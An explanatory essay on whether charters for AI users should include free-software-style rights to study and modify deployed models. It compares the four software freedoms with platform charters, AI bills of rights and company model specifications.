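# Should charters for AI users include a right to study and modify deployed models?

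## The four software freedoms and the parts of an AI model

A user charter lists what the users of a technology can expect from whoever runs it. It may be a manifesto, a bill, a model law or a company's own statement. Most charters for users of online platforms contain protective rights, which are rights to a certain kind of treatment, such as privacy or notice of a decision and a chance to appeal it. Since the 1980s, the free software movement has held that people should also be able to inspect, change and share the programs they use, which is a freedom over the system itself (a platform-level freedom). Various bodies now write charters for users of artificial intelligence (AI). Should these charters also include a platform-level freedom, in the form of a right to study and modify deployed models, meaning the AI models that the public uses?

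A right to study and modify deployed models would mean different things to different users, so an argument for it that works for one user may fail for another. A student who has downloaded a model and wants to retrain it needs little beyond permission. Someone who chats with a model on a company's website has no copy to retrain, so a right to modify would not help them unless the company had to hand something over.

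### The four freedoms

Richard Stallman started the GNU Project in 1983 to write an operating system that its users could control, and the Free Software Foundation (FSF) sponsors the work. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms, and nonfree if they lack any of them.

- Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. A photographer can use GIMP, a free image editor, for holiday snaps or for paid work, and need not tell its developers about either.
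- Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how the program works and to change it. A writer who dislikes a command in the text editor GNU Emacs can read the code behind it, rewrite it and go on working in the altered editor.
- Freedom 2 is the freedom to redistribute copies. A teacher can copy the VLC media player for every pupil in a class.
- Freedom 3 is the freedom to distribute your own modified versions. The office suite LibreOffice began this way in 2010, when a group of developers published their own version of OpenOffice.org.

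"Free" refers to liberty here, not price, and anyone may sell copies. The numbering starts at zero because the project had only three freedoms around 1990 and later put the freedom to run the program ahead of them because it was the most basic.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. Programmers write a program as source code, and for many programs a compiler then turns it into the executable file that the computer runs. People can run this file, but they can't make much sense of its contents. The GNU Project defines source code as the "preferred form of the program for making changes in", so the source is whatever form the developers edit, and a deliberately scrambled version does not count. This definition is difficult to apply to an AI model.

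Freedom 1 also has to work in practice. Some devices run the manufacturer's modified versions of a program but refuse to run the owner's, and the GNU Project regards the freedom to change the program as a pretence in that case. The freedoms do not, however, extend beyond the user's own copy. Freedom 3 gives nobody a right to take part in someone else's project. In his essay on web services, *Who does that server really serve?*, Richard Stallman accepts that the operator of a server ought to be able to change the software on it, since the computer belongs to the operator. Free software users therefore have a right to make and run their own version, but not to alter the version other people are using. Anyone who applies the idea to AI would presumably keep that limit.

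### Where the freedoms get their legal force

An author can make a program free by giving up the copyright, but the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a company could then alter the program and sell the result as a proprietary product, without passing the freedoms on to its users. Under copyleft, the author instead keeps the copyright and licenses the program on the condition that anyone who redistributes it, changed or unchanged, passes on the same freedoms. The project's main copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Its condition applies only to people who distribute the program, so a company can let the public use a modified version on its servers without releasing the source. The project wrote the GNU Affero GPL to require such a company to publish the source of its modified version. Copyleft is optional, and plenty of free software comes under licences without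 it.

Moglen (2001), a Columbia law professor writing as the FSF's general counsel, argued that the GPL is a licence rather than a contract. Copyright lets its holder stop others from copying, distributing and adapting a work, and a licence gives them permission to do so. In his view, people who distribute a GPL program have to keep to its terms because nothing else entitles them to distribute it. He reported that he had enforced the licence dozens of times in about ten years without going to court.

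Free software licences depend on a copyright holder who chooses to grant the four freedoms. If the owner of a proprietary program declines, users cannot invoke the GPL to demand its source code. A right in a charter for AI users would have to bind providers whether or not they agree. The success of free licences is therefore weak evidence that a charter right could work, because those licences have never applied to an original work without its owner's consent.

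Two terms from legal theory, "liberty" and "claim", make the difference easier to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains them, following the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it (the encyclopedia's preferred term is "privilege"). For example, anyone who finds a shell on the beach has a liberty to pick it up. A person has a claim that someone else do something if the other owes them a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to wages, for example, because the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them.

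A licence gives users a liberty. The GPL removes their duty not to copy and alter the program, and its copyleft condition imposes a duty only on people who choose to distribute it. A "right to modify" an AI model could likewise be a liberty. Users would do no wrong by retraining the model, even if the provider's terms of use prohibited it, but the provider would have no duty to help them. This liberty would be valuable to a student who has downloaded the model, but of no use to someone who can only reach it through a website.

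The same words could also express a claim. A modest claim would bar the provider from obstructing modification, for example by locking a phone so that it rejects an altered version of the model stored on it. A much larger one would require the provider to supply the model, or at least the tools to change it. The bare sentence "users have a right to modify the model" in a charter leaves all of these readings open, and they differ greatly in what they would cost and whom they would bind.

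The GNU Project also requires that a developer be unable to withdraw the freedoms from users who have done nothing wrong. Hohfeld calls this kind of protection an immunity, meaning that someone else lacks the power to change one's rights. A charter clause that a provider could cancel by updating its terms of service would fall short of the software freedoms even if its wording matched theirs.

### What an AI system consists of

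An AI model has no single text that corresponds to source code. Developers begin with training data, which includes text and often images and sound. The training code repeatedly runs this data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers in the network to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Swiss public institutions that gives an idea of the scale. The larger model has 70 billion parameters (weights, for practical purposes). The first version learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the new one continued from there with another 2 trillion.

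Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. This turns a model that only continues a text into one that answers questions and declines some of them. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again without the original training data. People disagree about whether this makes the weights the model's source, and about whether copyright covers them.

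A model's weights need inference code, which loads them and uses them to compute a reply to the user's message. Chat service providers typically add a system prompt and safety filters. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which the inference code places before the user's message. Safety filters, which are often separate, smaller models, check the message or the reply and can block either.

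When a chatbot refuses to answer, the cause might be the weights, the system prompt or a filter, and the refusal looks the same to the user in each case. Changing the system prompt means editing plain-English instructions. Changing the weights requires training, and removing a filter requires control of the software around the model.

The boundary between a model and the rest of an AI system is not well settled. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of this boundary were often ambiguous or inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the network), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The Open Source Initiative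 (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also counts the inference code as part of the model. Under either definition, the system prompt and the filters seem to fall outside the model, so a right to modify "the model" might not cover the parts that are easiest to change.

A court has already had to distinguish a model from the components around it. Sun and colleagues cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components around the model had led it to produce the material.

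*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, gives a more detailed list of 17 components. These include evaluation results, documentation of the data, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

### Four grades of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models with everything published. Four levels are enough to show how the user's position changes.

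Hosted chat is the grade most people know. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the user reaches it through an app or website. Programmers can often send requests from their own software too, but they still do not receive any part of the model. Stallman regards this arrangement as worse than proprietary software, because the user of a proprietary program at least has the executable file, while the user of a service has nothing to examine or change. He adds that running free software on the server would give freedom to the server's operator but not to the users. His essay is about services such as translation and photo editing, but the description fits a hosted model well. Users can still learn something by asking questions and comparing the replies, but they cannot inspect the model itself.

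With hosted fine-tuning, the user sends training examples, the provider trains a variant of the model on them, and the variant stays on the provider's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Users get a model that behaves differently but never see the weights. The provider decides which training examples to accept and how long to keep the variant running.

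An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. People can run such a model on their own machines, fine-tune it and share copies, which the developer cannot recall. Newspapers and companies often call these models open source, but most come without the training data or training code. Some licences, including Meta's for Llama, also restrict what people may use the model for, which is incompatible with freedom 0.

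The fullest grade of release includes the weights, data and code. The Open Source Initiative's definition of Open Source AI, which it derived from the four freedoms, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data. Developers need not publish the data itself if they describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Recent examples go further. Besides the weights, Xu and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints, the training code and the means to download all the training datasets. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) releases checkpoints from every major stage of training, along with the training code and the data mixtures.

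Even Apertus does not fit the software freedoms perfectly. Its models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but people who download them from the official page must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, whereas freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose without having to communicate with the developer about it. Models this open are uncommon. According to Xu and colleagues, they are becoming rarer as development gets more expensive, and they are still less capable than open-weight models.

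Many releases fall between these grades. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* gives the example of a developer who publishes the inference code but keeps the weights closed. People who are allowed to download a component also cannot always use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it, which depends on computing equipment and technical skill, among other things. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

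Any tally of the freedoms at each grade is provisional, because licences differ within a grade and experts disagree about how much a person needs in order to study a model. In *The Model Openness Framework*, the architecture, the final weights and some documentation are enough to study and modify a model, whereas the OSI also requires the code and the data information. The entries below assume a user with adequate equipment.

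| Grade of access (provisional) | Run for any purpose (0) | Study and change (1) | Redistribute copies (2) | Share modified versions (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Only on the provider's terms | No, apart from study by questioning | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Only on the provider's terms | Some change, little study | No | No |
| Open weights | Yes, if the licence allows every use | Change yes, study in part | Yes, if the licence allows | Yes, if the licence allows |
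| Weights with data and code | Yes, unless use terms apply | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows | Yes, if the licence allows |

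## What earlier charters for users of online platforms left out

Charters for users of online platforms go back at least to 2000, when the platforms were often games. *Declaring the Rights of Players* (Koster, 2000) includes a Declaration of the Rights of Avatars, the characters through which players act in virtual worlds. Raph Koster, who designed such worlds, including Ultima Online, offered the declaration as a thought experiment and modelled it on the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 and the US Bill of Rights. By 2007 attention had moved to social networks, and *A Bill of Rights for Users of the Social Web* (Smarr, Canter and colleagues, 2007) set out three rights over personal information. In 2010, people at the Computers, Freedom, and Privacy conference in San Jose spent three days discussing and drafting a longer list, then debated and voted on it on the fourth. The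 agreed text, *A Social Network Users' Bill of Rights* (Computers, Freedom, and Privacy, 2010), has 14 rights.

Other drafters did ask for some rights over the software. The Virtual Citizenship Association, a group of game professionals, players and free software advocates, wrote a social contract in 2007, which survives in the P2P Foundation's *Virtual Citizens Association*. Frank Karlitschek, the founder of the file-storage project ownCloud, wrote the *User Data Manifesto* (2013) about data kept on other people's servers. In *User Rights* (2013), the net artist Olia Lialina invited anyone to propose rights for computer users and to vote on other people's proposals.

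The table compares these texts with the four software freedoms. "No" means that a text has no clause on that freedom, not that its drafters opposed it.

| Document | Run (0) | Study and change (1) | Redistribute copies (2) | Share modified versions (3) | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koster, avatars (2000) | No | No | No | No | Published rules, fair punishment, free speech, privacy |
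| Smarr and colleagues, social web (2007) | No | No | No | No | Ownership, control and portability of personal data |
| Virtual Citizenship Association (2007), from the P2P Foundation | Yes, including on new game servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Free software, ownership of avatars, votes for players |
| Computers, Freedom, and Privacy, social networks (2010) | No | No | No | No | Honest policies, control of data, pseudonyms, appeal, exit |
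| *User Data Manifesto* (2013) | Implied | Inspection stated, change implied | Implied | Implied | Control of one's own data |
| Lialina, open list (2013) | On one's own computer | Reading source code; change on one's own computer | On one's own computer | On one's own computer | Undo, export, deletion, free software |

### Charters that took the owner for granted

Article 3 of Koster's declaration treats the software as belonging to somebody else. It starts from the "inalterable fact" that somewhere an individual controls the hardware, the software and the database of a virtual world, and it gives players "the right to know and demand the enforcement of the standards" by which this person uses that power. Koster also rewrote the declaration in everyday English as advice to administrators, where Article 3 begins, "Somewhere, there's a guy with his finger on the power button." In Hohfeld's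 terms, players have a claim to be told the rules, but neither a liberty nor a claim over the program that applies them.

His other articles follow the same pattern. Administrators may punish players only under a published code of conduct, need probable cause before they snoop, and must account for what they do. Players may help shape the code, but the administrator has the final say over it. A player can therefore cite several articles to complain about how the world is run, but none that would support building it differently.

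Many operators objected even to this. A colleague who saw Koster's draft replied that virtual worlds run on somebody's hardware, so rights for avatars would cut into the owner's property. Koster then showed the draft to a mailing list of administrators and designers and summarized their objections in three points. Two were that they did not want to give up control. The third was that they might be making a different sort of world, such as a game with harsh rules.

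The social web bill of 2007 is narrower. It gives users ownership of their profile data, their list of contacts and the stream of content they create. Users also control who sees this information and can give outside sites lasting access to it. Sites' duties cover open data formats and ways to export the data. These terms help users move their data to a competing service but give them no right to examine or alter the service they already use.

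The conference bill of 2010 begins with "Honor your privacy policy and terms of service" and ends with a right to delete one's account. Two of its rights relate a little more closely to the software. Under one, sites should support assistive and privacy-enhancing technologies, so users could bring some tools of their own. A screen reader, for example, changes what a blind person gets from a site without changing the site's code. The other is a right to know, worded "Show me how you are using my data". It entitles users to an explanation from the operator, whereas Freedom 1 would let them examine the software themselves.

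### Drafters who asked for the software

The Virtual Citizenship Association went furthest. Its founders held that online universes "should be licensed as Free Software", as a minimum guarantee of transparency. They promised to release their own code under the GPL and Lesser GPL, and to defend everyone's right to open new game servers without paying a fee, using identical data except for personal data. These commitments cover all four freedoms of free software, and the right to the game's data goes beyond them.

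Koster, in *Virtual Citizenship Association*, called the plan shortsighted. He wrote that it would be harder to make a profit if every world were free and open. Unofficial copies of a game server, known as gray shards, can do real damage to a small service, and he asked what would stop a company like Microsoft from cloning Puzzle Pirates, a small online game. He also thought that if players owned their data, operators could be sued whenever they lost some. He preferred a contract about "how operators have to treat players" to one "forcing particular business models on operators". Hardly anyone stated the choice between protective rights and platform-level freedoms more clearly, and Koster chose protective rights. But "forcing" seems too strong, since the association had promised only to *advocate* free software to the owners of closed worlds.

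The eighth and last point of Karlitschek's manifesto is a more modest request. It says that server software should be free and open source so that people can inspect the code and confirm that it works as specified. Such software would give users all four freedoms, but the stated purpose is only to let them check the code. Hugo Roy, who worked on the legal team of the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), later redrafted the manifesto. Roy considered the eighth point to be "about implementation" and merged it into a right to choose a platform. The new version, announced by FSFE (2015), had three rights, all concerned with users' data and their ability to leave. Free software was no longer a separate demand, though FSFE added that it was necessary to guarantee the last of these rights.

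Charters for the internet as a whole were more likely to cover software. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) Internet Rights Charter has a theme on free and open source software, and a draft charter from the Internet Rights & Principles Coalition has a clause on it. The omission is therefore more typical of charters addressed to operators of particular kinds of platform than of digital rights charters in general.

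Lialina's list is the closest thing to a poll, though it was tiny and its voters chose to take part. The right to "use free software on your own computer" drew 27 votes to 0, and the right to read source code drew 16 to 1. Owning one's data drew 21 to 0, and the right to undo a command drew by far the most support, with 47 to 1. These voters apparently valued free software about as much as data ownership, which the platform charters put first.

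But the popular entry applies only to the user's own computer, and a social network's main program does not run there. The entry on source code has no such limit. Its proposer, Danja Vasiliev, wanted people to be able to study the software they use, and Lialina added that the code should be readable, not just available. A commenter called despens disagreed, writing that the border between developers and users lies exactly between those who can read, understand and manipulate source code and those who cannot. Despens would have preferred systems built on languages simple enough for users to work in.

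Two years later, in an argument about keyboards, a commenter named Miranda doubted that anyone has a right to one and proposed instead that users should have "tools with functionality rivaling the tools used by the system's developers". This resembles the GNU Project's test for source code, which is whether the developers themselves would edit the program in that form. Miranda's proposal would also apply to a system that has no source code in the ordinary sense.

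### Why software freedom stopped at the server

Nobody had secured the four software freedoms for platform users before the platform charters were written, so leaving them out did not end an existing right. The freedoms came through software licences, which hardly applied to hosted platforms.

The GPL's copyleft condition binds only people who distribute a program, and a social network sends its users web pages, not the program on its servers. The Free Software Foundation acknowledges in the preamble to its *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* that the ordinary GPL lets such an operator keep its modified source private. The licence reaches only the software on the user's side. In January 2007, for example, the company behind the virtual world Second Life released its client, the program that players run at home, under the GPL, while the world itself runs on the company's servers.

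People at the FSF began discussing this gap in January 2002. They called it the "ASP loophole", after the application service providers that rented out software over the internet. Their discussions led to the Affero GPL, which extends the duty to share source code to modified programs that people use over a network. Version 3 came out in November 2007 (Visual Studio Magazine, *Affero General Public License V3 Released*, 2007).

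The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains the licence's purpose with the example of a developer, D, who improves a free program and runs it only on a private server. Under the ordinary GPL, the program's original author might never see the improvements, but under the Affero GPL the author can visit D's site, download the source and incorporate them. The beneficiary in this example is another programmer. Ordinary visitors to the site may also download the source, and could in principle use it to set up a rival site. But as the GNU Project admits, the source gives them no control over the computing on D's server, and does not show what other software there may be examining or changing their data. The licence also binds only those who build on a program that someone else has put under it, so a company that writes its platform from scratch can ignore it.

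Bradley Kühn, who devised the Affero clause, recalled in *Autonomo.us Computing* (2008) that he had "naïvely thought" a licence term would solve the problem of hosted software, and that he realised only much later how complex the problem was. By then he belonged to a group that had first met at the FSF in March 2008 and had produced the Franklin Street Statement (P2P Foundation, *Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services*).

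The statement combines free software with control of data, whereas the platform charters had covered only control of data. The group encouraged developers to use the Affero GPL and to build distributed replacements for centralised services. It encouraged service providers to run free software, publish their customisations and let users take their data elsewhere in a usable form. It encouraged users to consider carefully whether to use software on someone else's computer at all. These are recommendations, so users could not hold a provider to them. The group conceded that it had "not yet formally defined what might constitute a 'Free Service'". Looking back in 2012, one commentator on the P2P Foundation's page pointed to promising projects such as the social network Diaspora. Another judged that little had happened compared with the growth of commercial cloud services.

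Stallman later concluded that the search for a "free service" was a mistake in most cases. In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, he argues that a program is a work that exists in copies, whereas a service is an activity. He compares the program to a recipe, which other people can copy and alter, and the service to a person's cooking, which nobody can own a copy of. Since users of a service have no copy to run, change or pass on, the four freedoms do not apply, and he considers it meaningless to call the service free or nonfree. If the operator runs proprietary programs on the server, the operator is the one who certainly loses freedom.

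Stallman makes one exception, for services that do a user's own computing, which the user could have done alone with a copy of the right program. He calls this "Service as a Software Substitute" and tells people to reject it. He thinks most services are different because their main business is communication or publishing, and a program running in isolation on the user's computer can't communicate with anyone.

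Social networks and virtual worlds are mostly communication services, so a charter for their users that omitted the four freedoms roughly matched the views of the free software movement's founder on such services. The wrongs he thinks are possible in them are surveillance, misuse of data, deceptive design and unjust conditions of use, and the 2010 drafters addressed many of these.

### Why the drafters left the software out

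The simplest explanation is that the drafters overlooked access to software, and there is some evidence of this for the 2010 bill. *What rights should social network users have?* (Pincus, 2010), written by the conference's co-chair shortly before it took place, lists the recurring themes of earlier documents. They include transparency, control of data, the right to leave, due process and pseudonyms, but not access to software. The reading list in Computers, Freedom, and Privacy's *Talk:A Social Network Users' Bill of Rights* (2010) has eleven entries and goes back to John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of the independence of cyberspace, but it omits the Franklin Street Statement, which was then two years old. Earlier drafters had less existing work on software access to overlook. Koster wrote his declaration two years before the FSF's discussions began, and the social web bill came out two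 months before the third version of the Affero GPL.

Still, the people who wrote the two social network bills had more pressing grievances, and these probably explain more. Swift (2010), in *Privacy advocates craft social media 'bill of rights'*, reported Pincus as saying that the bill grew out of the furore over Facebook's privacy changes that April. Parsons, who helped to write the bill, noted in *On a Social Networking Bill of Rights* that many of its rights echo data protection law and the OECD's privacy guidelines. Messina knew the four people who wrote the 2007 bill. In *A bill of righteous intent*, he described them as people who joined every new network and were tired of entering their details and finding their friends again each time. He said the bill would also help companies that gathered data from several networks, including Plaxo, where Joseph Smarr worked. Source code would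 not have solved either problem. Even if a user had a complete copy of Facebook's software, their photos would still have been on Facebook's servers, under Facebook's settings, and their friends would still have been on Facebook.

The drafters also hoped that companies would sign. One of Koster's administrators had warned that any such charter would be voluntary and so should not alienate people. In 2011, Pincus's *What next for the Social Network Users' Bill of Rights?* proposed that sites adopt as many of the rights as they were "comfortable with". Moderation achieved little. Facebook objected to part of the bill, and Parsons called its response lukewarm at best and knew of no other network that had replied directly. A demand for source code would hardly have gone better, though it's unclear that leaving it out gained the drafters anything.

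Koster's declaration needs another explanation, because he mentioned the software and seven years later argued against opening it. He believed that a shared world must have someone in charge, and his preamble describes the administrator's complete power over participants as a matter of "physical law". Richard Bartle, who co-created the first virtual world, developed this idea in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006). He compares developers to gods because they can change the physics of their world, whereas a government can only act within it. He argues that players cannot depose the people who control the code, as they could a government, and that those people cannot give up their power. The developers of LambdaMOO, a text-based world, tried to make whatever changes their players asked for. The players could not agree on a form of government, but Bartle thinks the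 underlying reason the experiment failed was that the developers still had to choose whether to obey. He writes, "A deity with a parliament is still a deity." He allows that players might run a world as a co-operative and elect their gods under ordinary contract law, though nobody had tried this on a large scale.

Bartle makes a good case that somebody has to run each shared world, but that doesn't mean only one party may have the code. A player can copy the software and start another world without changing the original or its operator's power over it. In *World of Democracycraft*, Doctorow (2007) imagined an open-source world with elected rulers, which dissatisfied players could leave for a compatible one. He suspected that only the people running for office would enjoy it.

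The online game Ryzom put part of the idea into practice. After its first owner went bankrupt, players and former employees tried to buy the game and free its code. *Freeing a MMORPG* (Lee, 2006) reported that the FSF had pledged $60,000 and that the campaign expected to bid more than €200,000. The bid failed. In May 2010, a later owner released the client, server and tools under the Affero GPL and the artwork under a Creative Commons licence, according to *Ryzom devient entièrement libre !* (Letho, 2010). Ryzom's *Free Software FAQ* explains that the owner kept back the level design files to protect the integrity of the game and its story. One game with a troubled commercial history cannot settle Koster's worries about profit and cloning, but the owner could evidently publish the server code and keep running the official world. The remaining case against opening the software is therefore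 commercial, and the need for an operator adds little to it.

The need for an operator also depends on whether the service is shared. If one player could rewrite the physics of Ryzom's official world, everyone else in it would have to live with the result. Someone who asks a hosted AI model to correct a letter is doing their own work, and using a differently trained copy would not affect anyone else's letters. By Stallman's test, this looks like the user's own computing, the only kind of service he thinks users should fully control. The best reason for leaving the software out of a charter for virtual worlds is therefore much weaker for a charter about AI models.

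## What proposed rights for AI users contain

People who draft charters for AI users have more to draw on than was available when the platform charters were written. By 2022 the Affero GPL was fifteen years old, and a year later hobbyists were retraining language models at home. Yet none of the proposals described here would give users a right to study or modify a model, an omission they share with the platform charters. A few include a weak right similar to freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

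How much the omission matters depends on whom a charter is for. When an employer's software ranks a job applicant's CV, the applicant is subject to an AI system but does not use it. The applicant might want someone to examine the software but probably wouldn't expect to alter it, and free software never gave anyone control over another person's copy. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve the same CV is a user, and might well want to change how the chatbot behaves. A charter for applicants therefore doesn't need a right to modify models, but there should be a reason for leaving that right out of a charter for chatbot users.

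### Charters for people subject to AI decisions

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. All five are protective rights. The closest provision to freedom 1 recommended that developers give independent evaluators, such as researchers and journalists, access to their systems. An applicant could benefit from such study without seeing the software. The Blueprint was never legally binding, and since the change of administration in January 2025 the official copy has been on the archived Biden White House website.

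Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar lists of rights. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed a New York Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights as introduced in February 2026. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) reports that two House bills in the Philippines list five fundamental rights for every Filipino.

In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), the law professor Yuval Shany proposes an international document of this kind with seven principles, covering access to AI systems, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. Shany's examples of access concern better services rather than a freedom to run the software. For example, a patient might argue that the right to the highest attainable standard of health entitles them to a diagnosis made with the help of AI. This would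 be a claim against a health service, and the patient would not need to interact with the model.

Shany also describes two obstacles that a right to modify would face if proposed. Many human rights specialists resist new rights because they fear "rights inflation". Human rights law also does not easily bind private companies, because it developed mainly to restrain states.

A university may assess students with AI and also expect them to use it. According to Digital Watch's *Student AI rights framework unveiled*, the Student AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding proposal for US higher education, calls for notice when an institution uses AI, control over personal data and academic work, and a way to appeal decisions. That summary lists no right to study or modify a university's AI systems, such as its tutoring software.

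### Charters for people who use AI

*The AI users' Bill of Rights* (2023), an open letter on openletter.earth, calls for a bill of rights but doesn't list any rights. It has two signatures, from a designer in San Francisco and a website developer in Greensboro. The writers feared that rules against offensive output would restrict people who use AI to think and create, and they wanted to protect "the rights of individuals to use AI for creative expression", which is close to freedom 0. They also worried that models would be "neutered" for fear of causing offence. The obvious free software remedy is to give users the model and let them undo the changes, but the writers did not suggest this. They criticised regulation and did not challenge the companies' control of the models.

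The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for US states, written by staff of the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reported that more than 70 organisations had endorsed the approach and that a legislator had introduced the bill in Vermont.

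The bill would stop providers from using people's chats to target advertising and would require an adult's consent before a provider trained a model on them. Providers would have to remind users every hour that they were talking to a chatbot, and publish information about the chatbot every month. Users could download their own chat logs in a usable format, but they would have no right to examine the system that produced the replies. The bill's definition of training includes modifying a model, but this refers to changes the provider makes using users' chats, which users can consent to or refuse.

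Its liability rules could also discourage people from sharing modified models. A "chatbot provider" is anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, and providers are liable for injuries their chatbots cause even if they took all reasonable care. A volunteer who retrained an open-weight model to help people practise Welsh and published it as a chatbot would have to send the hourly reminders, assess the risks every month and maintain a written security programme. The original model's developer might also be liable, because the liability section covers providers who did not supply the chatbot to the user directly and has no exception for chatbots that someone else has altered. That risk would give developers a reason to keep their weights private. The drafters may not have had open models in mind, but a state that adopted their text would make freedom 3 riskier to exercise.

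The endorsers help explain these priorities. They include consumer organisations, unions, campaigns against sexual exploitation and groups founded by bereaved parents, but no free software organisation. The drafters compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. People who see chatbots this way want the manufacturer held responsible, and have little reason to want customers to modify the product.

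One of the endorsers, the Alliance for Secure AI, has a shorter list. The fact sheet that carries its name, *The AI Bill of Rights* (The Alliance for Secure AI, 2026), names six rights:

- to know that you are talking to a machine
- to consent as a parent
- to a human counsellor
- to your own face and voice
- to disclosure when AI has made a political advertisement
- to meaningful enforcement

The group says that Americans already take these protections for granted in other areas and that "none of this is radical". The list does not include altering a product you own, which is just as familiar to anyone who has worked on an old car.

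Florida has twice come close to passing an AI bill of rights. The committee version, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), lists twelve rights for residents. The first is a right to use AI to improve their own lives and those of others, "in accordance with the law". This is the nearest equivalent to freedom 0 in any of these bills, but under a later clause the list creates no "new or independent rights". The bill would therefore give residents no new freedom to use AI, and providers could still set narrower terms.

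The control on the list is parents' control over their children's use of AI. Parents could read a child's conversations with a companion chatbot and limit the hours of use. Other entries would let people stop a companion chatbot from posing as a living person or a copyrighted character without permission. The bill of rights might therefore protect a film studio against a user who retrained a model to talk like one of the studio's characters.

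The Florida Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026, but it died in the House nine days later (Florida Senate, 2026). In a special session in April, senators passed a refiled version by 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), and it failed in the House the next day (BillSponsor, 2026, *Florida Senate Bill 2*). The House had deferred to the federal government on AI for two years, but its new speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members in November to treat the dangers as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). Another attempt seems likely, but a chamber worried mainly about the dangers of AI is unlikely to add a right to modify it.

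### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise users

Two leading AI companies publish long documents about how their models should treat people. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), the company wrote that it wanted AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The Model Spec offers users much less than freedom 1, though that phrase could pass for a description of it.

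An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked OpenAI's rules first, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model and then those from users, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and named human agency as one of five values, still within boundaries that the company sets. Users can tell ChatGPT to be brief or blunt, but they lack what Hohfeld would call an immunity, because only OpenAI can change the boundaries and it can revise the whole document at any time.

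Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not use it against them. Claude should tell users when it cannot help with something, so they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. These rights are protective and useful. A model's developer can also train it to keep such commitments, which someone who only writes a manifesto cannot do.

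OpenAI released that earlier Model Spec, and Anthropic its constitution, under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may therefore copy, rewrite and republish these texts for any purpose. This gives the public all four freedoms over the descriptions of how the models should behave, but people still have hardly any of those freedoms over the models themselves.

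In the table comparing the main documents, "partly" marks a limited version of a freedom, and "absent" means that the document has no provision on it. The entries for Shany follow the white paper's themes, and those for students follow Digital Watch's summary. No document fully grants or expressly excludes any of the freedoms, though Florida's clause against new rights comes close to an exclusion.

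| Document | Mainly for | Run (0) | Study and change (1) | Redistribute copies (2) | Share modified versions (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Blueprint (2022) | People affected | Absent | Partly: study by independent evaluators | Absent | Absent |
| Shany (2025) | People affected | Partly: access to AI services | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Student AI Bill of Rights (2026) | Both | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
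| openletter.earth (2023) | Users | Partly: use for expression | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) | Users | Absent | Absent, apart from one's own chat logs | Absent | Absent, and liability for those who share |
| The Alliance for Secure AI (2026) | Both | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Florida Senate, committee version (2026) | Both | Partly: lawful use, but no new right | Absent | Absent | Absent |
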